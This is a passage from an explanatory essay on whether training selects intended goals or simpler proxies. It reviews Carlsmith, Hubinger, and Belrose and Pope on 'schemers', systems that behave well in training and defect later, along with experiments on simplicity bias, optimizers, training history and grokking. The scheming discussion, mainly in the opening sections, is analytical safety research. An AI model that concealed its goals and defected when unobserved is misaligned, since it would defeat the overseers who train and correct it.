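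Whether a saving that small matters depends on how training uses simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler algorithm frees parameters for other work that earns reward. On that account, freeing 50 parameters in a trillion would help very little, and even less in a larger network. In the simple model of the odds, however, the advantage depends on the number of bits saved, not their share of the network. With $\beta = 1$, a 7-bit advantage makes the schemer 128 times as likely as the aligned system. If larger networks had a stronger bias, this advantage would grow with scale instead of shrinking. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger imagines training choosing systems in proportion to their simplicity, but Carlsmith declines to assume this.

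Carlsmith also doubts that the planning terms are equal, because a schemer has to work out when to behave and when to defect, and the machinery for that may need parameters of its own. He is skeptical, too, of the strange goals he thinks Hubinger's argument implies. If training chose the simplest possible long-term goal regardless of what it rewarded, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximize hydrogen because that goal happened to be simpler. If training instead makes the things it deals with simpler to pursue, the designers' goal would benefit as well, since few things come up in training as often. And if training keeps pushing every goal toward something simpler, a would-be schemer's goal would change too, which takes away much of its reason to scheme.

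Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the assumption behind Hubinger's sum that a system is a general planning engine with a slot for a goal, which can be changed while everything else stays the same. They see no reason to expect training to produce such a slot. An engine that could serve any goal would have to keep information irrelevant to its current one, and networks trained as a whole for a task generally do better than ones assembled from separate reusable modules. On their view, a goal is a summary of a system's behavior rather than a part that causes it, so there is no goal term to shorten.

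Belrose and Pope add that an explicit objective inside a system might not describe what the system does. They imagine a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit, and picks the one with the lowest score. If it considered enormous numbers of plans, they expect it to find odd ones that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to hack the hospital to avoid lawsuits, because the scoring part was trained on ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give such a plan an extreme score.

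The objection weakens the argument about scheming much more than it weakens the general case for proxies. An agent can learn to "run right" without a goal slot, and the networks in the 2020 experiments used the simplest feature without having goals. Belrose and Pope leave open which patterns in a system's training data will dominate in unfamiliar situations.

They also criticize the appeal to simplicity. If "simple" means having a short description in a code that assigns shorter descriptions to likelier solutions, then the claim that simple solutions are likely is true by definition and can't support anything. If it means favored by the biases that networks actually show, they think those biases count against scheming, since networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply in response to a subtle cue. Finally,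 they apply the same reasoning to a network that memorizes its training data. It can do something trivial on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so it should be simpler than a network that generalizes. They conclude that the reasoning is bad, because networks do generalize.

The parody fails if simplicity means description length, because it leaves out the bits needed to store the memorized answers. Belrose and Pope mention a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 19,999 possible sums, so storing one answer takes about 14.3 bits and storing all 992 takes about 14,200, far more than a rule for addition. A schemer stores no such list. It works out the right answer each time, as an aligned system does, so it keeps whatever simplicity advantage its goal has.

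In the comments on their essay, one reader argues that counting possible goals and comparing their simplicity are two forms of the same argument. A description that leaves the goal blank is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, but a very large number of goals could fill the blank, and most of them are bad. Another reader points to CoinRun, where agents learned to go for the coin when 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fit those levels, but they are presumably more complicated. The first reader replies that CoinRun agents are nowhere near capable of scheming, and that for a system that could scheme, every goal would fit the training data, so adding counterexamples would no longer help.

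*counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that picking a future AI system's goals "at random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how they are picked. It compares this to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's two ends are picked at random, 1/2 if the chord is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on it, and 1/4 if the chord's midpoint is picked at random inside the circle. A critic in the comments replies that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space of goals one might choose. The writer answers that only a vanishing fraction of the possible DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet a selection process can produce legs again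 and again without much difficulty. Whether training can do the same for the goals that designers want depends on how training selects among goals.

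## The case that simplicity alone does not decide

A third view holds that a general preference for simplicity predicts neither the intended goal nor the proxy, because what counts as simple for a network depends on its architecture, its optimizer (the method that adjusts its weights) and what it learned earlier. The arguments on both sides compare $K_{\text{intended}}$ with $K_{\text{proxy}}$ as if each goal had one fixed description length. If a change in the training setup can reverse which goal is shorter to describe, a stronger preference for the shorter one could favor either goal. Researchers have varied architecture, optimizer and training history in separate experiments, all with small networks.

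### Architecture

Each unit in a network applies a nonlinear function, called an activation function, to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged. Earlier work found that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions largely because of ReLU. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this finding to adjust the bias by learning new activation functions.

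They represented each activation function as a line through about 50 movable points. An inner loop trained a small network from scratch with the function held fixed, and an outer loop moved the points so that the next network would do better on held-out data. To measure complexity, they followed a straight path from one training example to another and added up how much the network's output rose and fell along the way.

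Searching for a better activation function improved image classification very little. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a smoothed version already in wide use. The gain was larger when the network had to output the class of the same images as a number, so that a picture of a seven should produce the value 7. On photographs of house numbers, the learned function raised accuracy from 42.9 to 54.1 percent, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tables of real-world data, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity differed from table to table.

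The test most relevant to proxies used collages of a digit and a photograph, like those in the 2020 experiments on simplicity bias but with ten classes instead of two. A ReLU network again relied on the digit alone, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph matched the label. Teney and colleagues then learned two activation functions, one on validation images where only the digit was informative and one on validation images where only the photograph was. Each function shifted networks toward the half of the collage that was informative in its validation images. The training images were the same in both cases, so the training data alone did not determine which feature a network used.

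The shift was incomplete. Even with the function learned for photographs, networks recognized them less well than a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough further training they came to rely mainly on the digits again. The search also needed validation images in which the digit was misleading. A designer who has such counterexamples, and knows which half of the image is the intended one, could add them to the training data instead. The experiment is good evidence that architecture can affect which feature a network relies on, but its method can't reach the intended goal unless the designer already knows how to test for it.

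Teney and colleagues also reused their activation functions in networks of other widths, and the gains carried over. They see this as consistent with their earlier finding that width changes how much a network can fit but not which functions it favors. If that holds generally, widening a network would not produce the stronger pull toward the intended goal that optimists expect, or a stronger pull toward a simpler proxy. But the networks were small and of the simplest kind, and the reuse test compared accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about the bias.

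### Optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its weights. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The change to a matrix of weights is a sum of changes in independent directions, some normally much larger than others. Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, makes them all about the same size before applying them.

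Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, worked out the consequences for a two-layer network with no activation function. Suppose the data contain several independent patterns, and pattern $k$ has strength $s_k$. Gradient descent learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, and the wait before it picks up each one is proportional to $1/s_k$. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at the same rate. After time $t$, the amount it has learned of pattern $k$ is

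$$\min(t^2,\, s_k)$$

When two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes about four times as long to learn the weak one, so for a while it has learned only the strong one. Simplified Muon learns equal amounts of both until $t = 1$, when it finishes the weak pattern, and finishes the strong one at $t = 2$.

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small image network on handwritten digits. Every training image also had one lit pixel whose position matched the digit, so the pixel was a perfectly correlated shortcut. On some test images, the pixel pointed to a different digit. At the default brightness, the network trained with gradient descent mostly followed the digit on these test images, while the one trained with Muon on the same training images mostly followed the pixel.

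When they varied the pixel's brightness, gradient descent reached higher accuracy than Muon on plain digits if the pixel was faint, and lower accuracy if it was bright. They attribute this to the order of learning. Gradient descent learns the stronger pattern first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the shortcut when it is bright. Muon learns both together in either case, which helps with a bright pixel and hurts with a faint one.

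The position of a single pixel takes the same number of bits to describe however bright the pixel is, so the shortcut's description length stayed constant while the outcome changed. The shortcut's efficiency did change, as the wall signal's did in the earlier linear example. Description length would not have predicted the result for either optimizer.

Probes on the last layer of both networks could recover the digit and the pixel, so the optimizer affected how heavily a network relied on each one, not whether it could detect them. The difference between the networks persisted in a run ten times as long and, again depending on brightness, when only 90 or 95 percent of the training images had the pixel. One weakness is that the comparison across brightness levels uses each network's best accuracy on plain digits at any point in training. A designer could find that point only by testing on images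 without the shortcut.

An earlier study, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about gradient descent. It compared gradient descent with Adam, long the default optimizer for deep networks, on images of digits with a small colored patch in the corner, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. When the researchers swapped the colors at test time, the network trained with Adam classified 86 percent of images correctly, compared with 66.6 percent for the one trained with gradient descent. Pattern strength would explain both results if the colored patch was the stronger signal, since Adam, like Muon, did worse than gradient descent with a faint pixel and better with a bright one.

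An optimizer's advantage may also depend on the kind of rule. In another experiment in *The Rich and the Simple*, the network could learn the reliable rule in steps, because one of its inputs was informative by itself. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) contrasts such rules with parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an even number of ones. Knowing only some of the bits gives no information about the answer, so there is no easy first step. An advantage on a rule that can be learned in steps may not carry over to parity.

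The choice of optimizer can also determine whether a network learns a general rule. In another test by Dragutinović and colleagues, a linear network had to turn four numbers into four fixed outputs. The numbers could enter through any of seven input channels and leave through any of seven output channels, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. With gradient descent, the network learned one shared rule that worked on all 49. With simplified Muon, it fitted the 14 equally well but failed on the others, because it had memorized each combination separately.

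Similar results for a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, were less robust. The transformer learned to step around a cycle of eight numbers, with steps such as 1, 2 and −1. It generalized to an unseen step when trained with gradient descent but not with Muon. But it failed on that step even with gradient descent when the researchers used cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, or added either of two standard transformer components.

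### Training history

Two agents with the same architecture and optimizer can end up with different goals if their earlier training differed. Brown and Young tested this with agents in mazes on an 8-by-8 grid. In each stage of training, an agent earned a reward for reaching an object of one color and shape, such as a red cross, and received a small penalty for every other step. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The researchers then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a second object, for a total of 108 agents, including the original 12.

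Every agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, drawn from 24 that included a new color and two new shapes. For each pair, the researchers ran 100 mazes and counted which object the agent reached first. Training with one goal per maze had given no reason to prefer one of two unfamiliar objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $v$ for each agent and modeled the choice as

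$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over all 298 agents, including those trained with a distracting object in the maze. An agent's preferences among 24 objects therefore fit a single scale fairly well, though an agent can still consistently prefer a proxy.

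The general preference for shape over color depended on the particular shape and color. An agent trained on a red cross later favored crosses over red objects, but one trained on a red diamond favored red objects over diamonds, which it favored only weakly. Black attracted agents less than any other feature, and it was also the color of the maze walls. "Black" takes no longer to describe than "red", so the difference probably comes from how easily the network could pick out the object. Brown and Young note that the general preference for shape matches a known tendency of convolutional networks, the type they used.

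Agents kept their preferences for individual features of earlier goals. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more and crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

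Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum over its features. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target $T$. If the agent already gives the object a value of $v$, and its two features are equally easy to learn, each feature gains

$$\frac{T - v}{2}$$

With a target of 2 and every feature starting at 0, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross then already has a value of 1 because it is red, so training on it in the second stage adds only 0.5 each to red and cross. The table shows the results of this calculation for four training histories.

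| Training history | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent that trained only on the red cross would be indifferent between a blue cross and a red ring. The agent that trained on the red diamond first would value the ring at 1.5 and the blue cross at 0.5, so it would usually go for the ring, even though both agents had most recently trained on the same goal. "Go to the red thing" already earned some of the reward in the second stage, so training strengthened it and left less for the agent to learn about crosses. A proxy that an agent picks up early could survive later training in the same way.

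The real model lets features differ in how easily agents learn them. In its fitted values, training on a red cross puts about two thirds of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond puts only about 44 percent there, which matches the contrast between those two agents. With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the favored object about 87.7 percent of the time. Using only the most recent goal gave 77.3 percent, and using both goals without their order gave 87.1 percent. An agent's earlier training goal therefore matters a good deal, but the order matters little on average, although it made a clear difference when the two goals shared a feature.

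Brown and Young used one network design and one random seed per agent, so some differences between individual agents could be due to chance. They did the study because developers train large AI models in several stages, starting with prediction and ending with reinforcement learning. Maze experiments can't show whether early goals persist as strongly in those models.

### Whether practical networks share one bias

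A defender of either side can reply that the details vary but every setup people actually use shares the bias, and there is good support for this. Teney and colleagues accept that simplicity bias is very effective on average and note that transformers and language models have it too. They also think researchers arrived at ReLU and its relatives by trial and error, so few practical networks use the unusual activation functions their search discovered. In their 2020 experiments, Shah and colleagues found the same bias in all three types of network. The dependence on history is also regular, since a model with a few dozen numbers captures much of it.

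The optimizer results support the reply more than they first appear to. Muon and plain gradient descent differ most, but Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain gradient descent. Adam and Muon, which people do use for large models, differed from plain gradient descent in the same direction as each other, for both faint and bright pixels. Large models may therefore have more similar biases than the range of possible optimizers suggests.

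But a shared bias does not determine whether a network learns the intended goal or the proxy. When the same network was trained with gradient descent alone, making the pixel brighter was enough to make it rely on the shortcut instead of the digit. The same bias favored the intended feature in one dataset and the misleading one in the other. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how strong each signal is for that network, and neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic argument includes that information.

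The size of the gap between the two goals probably matters too. In the 2020 experiments, where one feature was far simpler than the rest, switching between standard architectures made no difference. In the pixel experiment, where the two signals were closer in strength, the outcome depended on the optimizer. Nobody has measured how large the gap is between a goal such as honesty and its most likely proxies, so it isn't clear which of these cases real systems resemble.

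One could try to measure the bias of a particular training setup directly. When Brown and Young fitted their model only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted agents trained in two stages much better than chance. But every agent had 4.8 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether preferences measured in a small network would hold in a larger one.

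## Does the preference for simple functions grow with network size?

The optimistic argument needs larger networks to prefer simple functions more strongly than smaller ones do. Evidence for this often supports something weaker, so three claims need separating:

- Large networks have a simplicity bias.
- The bias gets stronger as a network grows.
- It gets stronger under the particular measure of simplicity on which the intended goal and the proxy differ.

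The optimistic argument depends on the last of these. There is good evidence that the bias exists, but the evidence that it grows is mixed and depends on whether the network gets wider (more units in each layer) or deeper (more layers). None of the studies below tests whether it grows in the sense that matters for goals.

### Why simple functions fill more of the space

A simple function tends to need only a few of a network's weights, so the others can take any value. Suppose a network has 10 weights and each is either 0 or 1, which makes 1,024 possible settings. If a simple rule needs particular values for 3 weights, the other 7 can be anything, so 128 settings compute it, or 1 in 8. If a complicated rule needs particular values for 8 weights, only 4 settings compute it, or 1 in 256. Weights picked at random would therefore compute the simple rule 32 times as often as the complicated one.

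Now add 10 weights that neither rule uses. Each rule has 1,024 times as many settings as before, but so does the whole space. The shares are still 1 in 8 and 1 in 256. With $N$ weights in total, a rule that fixes $m$ of them has a share of

$$\frac{2^{N-m}}{2^N} = 2^{-m}$$

and $N$ cancels. Counting explains why a network of any size would favor simple functions, but it gives no reason to expect a larger one to favor them more. For that, the extra weights would have to add relatively more ways of computing the simple rule than the complicated one. Real networks might work like that, but somebody has to measure it.

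### Evidence that the bias exists

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured these shares in a small system. The network had to answer yes or no for each combination of seven binary inputs. The 128 combinations allow $2^{128}$ possible functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity $K$ by how well its list of 128 answers compresses. The probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$.

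That rate is important because the number of functions grows as about $2^K$, which cancels the fall in each function's probability. The network was therefore about as likely to produce a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. With a slightly weaker bias, most random draws would be complicated functions, because there are so many more of them. If the probability fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, a random draw would be $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely to have complexity 120 as complexity 20.

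Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in some networks by using the tanh activation function and drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the correct function was simple, networks with the strong bias made far fewer errors than those with the weak one. The gap narrowed as the correct function became more complicated, and both did badly on very complicated functions. Even the weak bias made the simplest functions about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function.

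This is good evidence that the bias exists and that it helps networks generalize. But the strongly biased network tended to err toward simplicity. The function it learned most often was simpler than the correct one, matching it on all 64 training cases but differing elsewhere, as a proxy does.

The same study gives little support to the idea that the bias grows. Mingard and colleagues found that their small trained networks closely matched calculations for an infinitely wide network. They conclude that size is not an important factor in why networks generalize at all, though width may affect how well a network that already generalizes performs. They report that they could not make the bias much stronger. This suggests that $\beta$, in the formula for the odds between a proxy and the intended rule, stays near 1 as networks grow.

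### Double descent and the case for growth

Classical statistics predicts that a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, then rises once the model is flexible enough to fit the noise in its training data. In double descent, the error rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again as the model keeps growing. Belkin and colleagues drew machine learning researchers' attention to this in 2019, and many took it for a mystery of deep learning. Wilson traces double descent back to at least 1989, in work by Opper and colleagues, and reproduces it with a linear model whose inputs are noisy copies of the answer.

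A small version of that linear model shows why the error falls again. Suppose there is one training example whose correct answer is 1, and the model's only input is a noisy copy of that answer, which reads 0.1. The model needs a weight of 10 to fit the example, so it outputs 10 on a new case where the copy correctly reads 1. If the model also has a second copy, which reads 1.1 on the training example, infinitely many pairs of weights fit. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.08 and 0.90. With those weights, the larger model outputs 0.98 on a new case where both copies read 1.

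Both models fit the data with the smallest weights they can. The small model could fit the data in only one way. The larger model could fit it in more ways, and the one with the smallest weights was simpler than the small model's solution. So finding that larger networks learn simpler functions doesn't show that they have a stronger bias toward simplicity.

Wilson does think that larger networks often have a stronger bias, and he gives several kinds of evidence. One is effective dimensionality, which estimates how many of a network's weights the training data really determine:

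$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + c}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is how sharply the training error rises when the weights move in direction $i$, and $c$ is a fixed constant. If three directions have values of 100, 1 and 0.01 and $c$ is 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.50 + 0.01, so the data determine about one and a half of the three directions. Maddox and colleagues found that larger networks had lower effective dimensionality after training. In the version of their experiment that Wilson presents, which uses image networks of increasing width, effective dimensionality rises until the network can fit all its training data and falls only after that. Wilson notes that many large language models are not overparameterized, so it is less clear that the result applies to them.

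Evidence from compression comes closest to showing that description length falls with network size. Wilson reports that, after training and compression, a larger network can take up less memory than a smaller one. Recent bounds on a solution's error depend on its compressed size, so they get tighter as networks grow. For one image classifier with millions of parameters, Lotfi and colleagues could guarantee an error rate of at most 16.6 percent with 95 percent confidence.

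*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) tested language models on number sequences that short formulas can generate, so the complexity of each sequence was known. GPT-3 reliably preferred the less complex sequences, and its "bigger and better" versions did so more strongly. But those versions differed in training as well as size, so the result doesn't show how much of the increase came from size alone. GPT models with random weights also had a simplicity bias, so at least some of the bias comes from the architecture.

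Wilson explains the growth by the volume of flat solutions, whose weights can change a good deal without raising the training error. Adding parameters can increase this volume exponentially. In the counting example, though, the ten spare weights multiplied the number of settings for the simple rule by 1,024 without changing its share. For the bias to grow, the volume of flat solutions must grow faster than that of the other solutions that fit the training data, and Wilson thinks it does. He calls the reason for the stronger bias an open question and says researchers are in the early stages of understanding how scale affects it.

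### Width, depth and the optimizer

If networks learn simple functions because those functions fill more of the weight space, then random weights that happen to fit the training data should do about as well on new data as weights found by training. Wilson cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that found this. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the original starting weights had made training stall early. They produced 2,000 networks by each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, training reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and random drawing reached 82.8 percent. With better-scaled starting weights, training reached 96.3 percent, while random drawing did no better than before.

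Peleg and Hein then varied the size of three types of network, using pairs of classes from two image datasets and at most 32 training images. They attributed an effect of size to the architecture if it appeared in both random and trained networks, and to the optimizer if it appeared only in the trained ones.

Trained networks did better as they got wider, but randomly drawn ones did about equally well at every width. The probability that a random network fitted the training data also stayed the same, as the shares did in the counting example. Trained networks also gained a larger margin with width, meaning that an image could change more before the network's answer flipped. A larger margin is one sense of simplicity, but its growth came from the optimizer, which counts against the explanation from volume. The narrowest network could also represent a good solution, since it did well when Peleg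 and Hein trained it on 400 images, but training on a handful of images didn't find that solution.

Randomly drawn networks got worse as they got deeper, and trained ones got worse or stayed level. Deeper random networks were also less likely to fit the training data, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that they compute more complex functions. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture because random and trained networks behaved alike. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general, and note that deeper networks can do very well with enough data.

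Pakman and colleagues used larger training sets and found a small benefit from width even without training. Their networks' weights can take only two values, so volume is the number of weight settings. There were too many settings to check one by one, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics that flips a few weights at a time and steers away from levels of accuracy it has already visited often. They estimated the number of settings at each level from the amount of steering needed to visit every level equally. The table gives the most common accuracy on new images among settings that fit all the training data, and the average accuracy on new images of networks trained by gradient descent. The wider network has about twice as many weights as the base network.

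| Images and number of training examples | Random, base | Random, wider | Trained, base | Trained, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 30 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| Digits, 300 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| Digits, 600 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 33.4% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 62.0% | 76.5% | 77.5% |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 79.6% |

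Doubling the width raised the accuracy of the random solutions in five of six comparisons, but never by more than 2.4 points. It raised the accuracy of the trained networks in all six, though none of the gains clearly exceeds the spread between training runs. Increasing the number of digits from 30 to 600 raised the accuracy of the base network's random solutions by 46.5 points. Pakman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peleg and Hein over width to the particular networks and datasets.

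The results on depth conflict even more. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, an extra layer improved the random solutions in three comparisons and worsened them in the other three. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks of three depths on standard image datasets, and the deeper ones made more errors, which they attribute to a weaker simplicity bias. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reports the opposite result for a small network that classified points on a spiral, where the most common solutions became more accurate as the network got deeper.

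These results suggest that trained networks probably prefer simple functions somewhat more as they get wider, while depth has no consistent effect. But most of the results measure accuracy on new data, which is only indirect evidence about simplicity. The networks were also very small, except in the comparison of GPT-3 versions.

### Simple by which measure?

A stronger bias would affect the choice between a goal and its proxy only if the two differ on the simplicity measure for which the bias grows. In the system of seven binary inputs, suppose the intended rule is "answer with input 2" and the proxy is "answer with input 1". The training data contain only the 64 combinations in which those two inputs agree, so both rules are right on every training case. They disagree on all of the other 64.

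Mingard and colleagues measure a function's simplicity by how well its list of answers compresses. If the list runs in ordinary counting order, the proxy's answers are 64 noes followed by 64 yeses, and the intended rule's are four alternating blocks of 32. The proxy's list has fewer blocks, so it counts as slightly simpler by this measure. But this difference comes only from the order of the list. A fully connected network with random starting weights treats all its inputs alike, and these training data don't distinguish input 1 from input 2, so the network is equally likely to learn either rule. Making the network larger can't change that, however much it strengthens the bias.

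Changing the inputs can change which goal training favors. If input 1 carries a stronger signal than input 2, as the wall did in the earlier linear example, training will tend to favor the proxy, although neither goal's list of answers has changed. An experiment that tracked how well the answers compress across network sizes would miss this difference in efficiency. The studies of network size measured answer strings, number sequences, file sizes, margins and effective dimensionality, and none compared two goals that earned the same reward.

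A larger network may also represent coins more accurately, which would make the intended goal simpler to encode even if the network's preference for simple functions were no stronger.

### What a stronger bias does when two rules fit

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the bias does grow in the relevant sense. Mingard and colleagues use Bayes' rule to predict which function $f$ a network will learn from a training set $S$:

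$$P(f \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

$P(f)$ is the probability of the function before training, and $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 if it fits every training example and 0 otherwise. For a proxy and an intended rule that both fit, $P(S \mid f)$ is 1 in each case and $P(S)$ is the same, so only the ratio of their starting probabilities remains. If those probabilities fall as $2^{-\beta K}$, the ratio is the earlier formula for the odds. When the proxy is 3 bits shorter, a network that learns one of the two picks the proxy as often as this:

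| Strength of the bias, $\beta$ | Chance of learning the proxy | Chance of learning the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% |

If the intended rule were the shorter one by 3 bits, the two columns of percentages would swap. A stronger bias therefore makes the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better. Researchers could look for this effect by training many copies of a network from different random starting weights on data that fit two rules. If the bias grows with size, copies of a larger network should agree more often on which rule they follow.

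This happens only when the training data contain no counterexample, which can occur by chance. If one level in 1,000 is a counterexample and an agent trains on 1,000 levels drawn at random, the chance that it never sees one is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent.

Whether the intended rule or a shortcut is likely to be simpler may depend on how hard the task is. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that the problems people most want machine learning to solve took nature millions of years and have puzzled engineers for decades, so a very simple solution that seems to work is probably a shortcut. The paper uses a deliberately small network to detect such shortcuts. On an easy task the simple solution may well be the intended one, but on a hard task a stronger simplicity bias would probably favor the shortcut.

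## Does longer training move a network from a proxy to the intended goal?

A stronger simplicity bias would make a network's choice between two rules more predictable, but it would not make the intended rule more likely. Longer training might still lead the network to the intended rule. Networks can change a great deal after they have fitted all their training data. In grokking, for example, they go from memorizing answers to using a rule that works on new cases. The optimistic argument assumes that further training would also replace a proxy with the intended goal. Whether grokking supports that assumption depends on why it happens.

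### How a network groks

Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2021, in small networks that learned arithmetic. In the best-studied case, addition modulo 113, a network trains on some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumps to nearly 100 percent long after it has memorized the training pairs.

Networks can take much longer to generalize than to memorize. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) trained 20 networks to combine permutations of five objects. All 20 had memorized their training examples by step 390, but the median network took 64,050 steps to generalize, and the slowest took 160,500.

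Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network adds once it has grokked. It treats each number as an angle and adds two angles with a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, so adding 113 always makes a whole number of turns. The network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest at the correct sum. With $k = 1$, for example, 100 + 50 is one full turn plus 37 steps, so 37 gets the highest score. The same small mechanism handles every pair, whereas memorizing requires storing each answer separately.

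Nanda and colleagues also tracked this mechanism during training. It grew gradually, long after the network had memorized its training pairs, and in a final phase the network cleared out the memorized answers. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came from a gradual change inside the network.

### Why the general rule wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch as a competition between a mechanism that memorizes and one that generalizes. Both get every training example right. But training minimizes more than the number of errors:

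$$\text{total loss} = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p_i + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

$D$ is the number of training examples, $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer on example $i$, and $\theta$ is the list of all its weights. The first term keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, even when every answer is already right, so it pushes the weights to grow in magnitude. The second term is weight decay, which shrinks them, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

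Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the network scores the correct one 4 points higher. The first term is then about 0.018, whether the network memorizes or uses the general rule. If memorizing takes weights whose squares add up to 30, and the rule takes weights whose squares add up to 10, then with $\alpha = 0.001$ the total is 0.033 for memorizing and 0.023 for the rule. Training can still lower the total by shifting from memorized answers to the rule, because the rule produces the same scores with smaller weights.

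Efficiency explains why the network eventually relies on the rule, but a delay also requires the rule to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simplified model. Each mechanism was a fixed table of answers, and training adjusted only how much each table contributed. The model grokked when the general table was more efficient than the memorizing table but slower to grow. When the general table was less efficient, it never took over. When both tables could grow equally fast, the model did well on new cases from the start.

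Memorizing gets less efficient as the training set grows, because the network has to store something for nearly every new example. The general rule gives the right answer on new examples without any extra weight. Varma and colleagues measured both effects in small transformers. To isolate memorizing, they trained networks on random labels, which leave no rule to find. To isolate the rule, they trained networks on large datasets and kept those that got over 95 percent of their output from the angle mechanism. To produce scores of a given size, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the weights the other networks needed stayed the same size.

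There should therefore be a critical dataset size, below which memorizing is more efficient and above which the rule is. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted an effect they called ungrokking, which to their knowledge nobody had reported. They trained networks on all the pairs until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a smaller subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the pairs left out fell from perfect to almost zero. The fall was sharp and happened at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. Their account predicts this too, since changing $\alpha$ changes the penalty on both mechanisms without changing which one has the smaller penalty. They found the same pattern in several other tasks.

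Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, a late improvement that stops partway because the two mechanisms are about equally efficient. This was possible under their theory but not guaranteed, since training could also have settled on one mechanism or the other. They ran 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, which is 12 to 16 percent of the full table. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended with middling accuracy, one of which reached 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully. They guess that most of the 6 would also have generalized fully with more training.

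Ungrokking is the stronger evidence, because the theory predicted both the threshold and its independence from weight decay. It also shows that a network can lose a general rule through further training, even if the only change is the removal of some examples.

### What sets the delay

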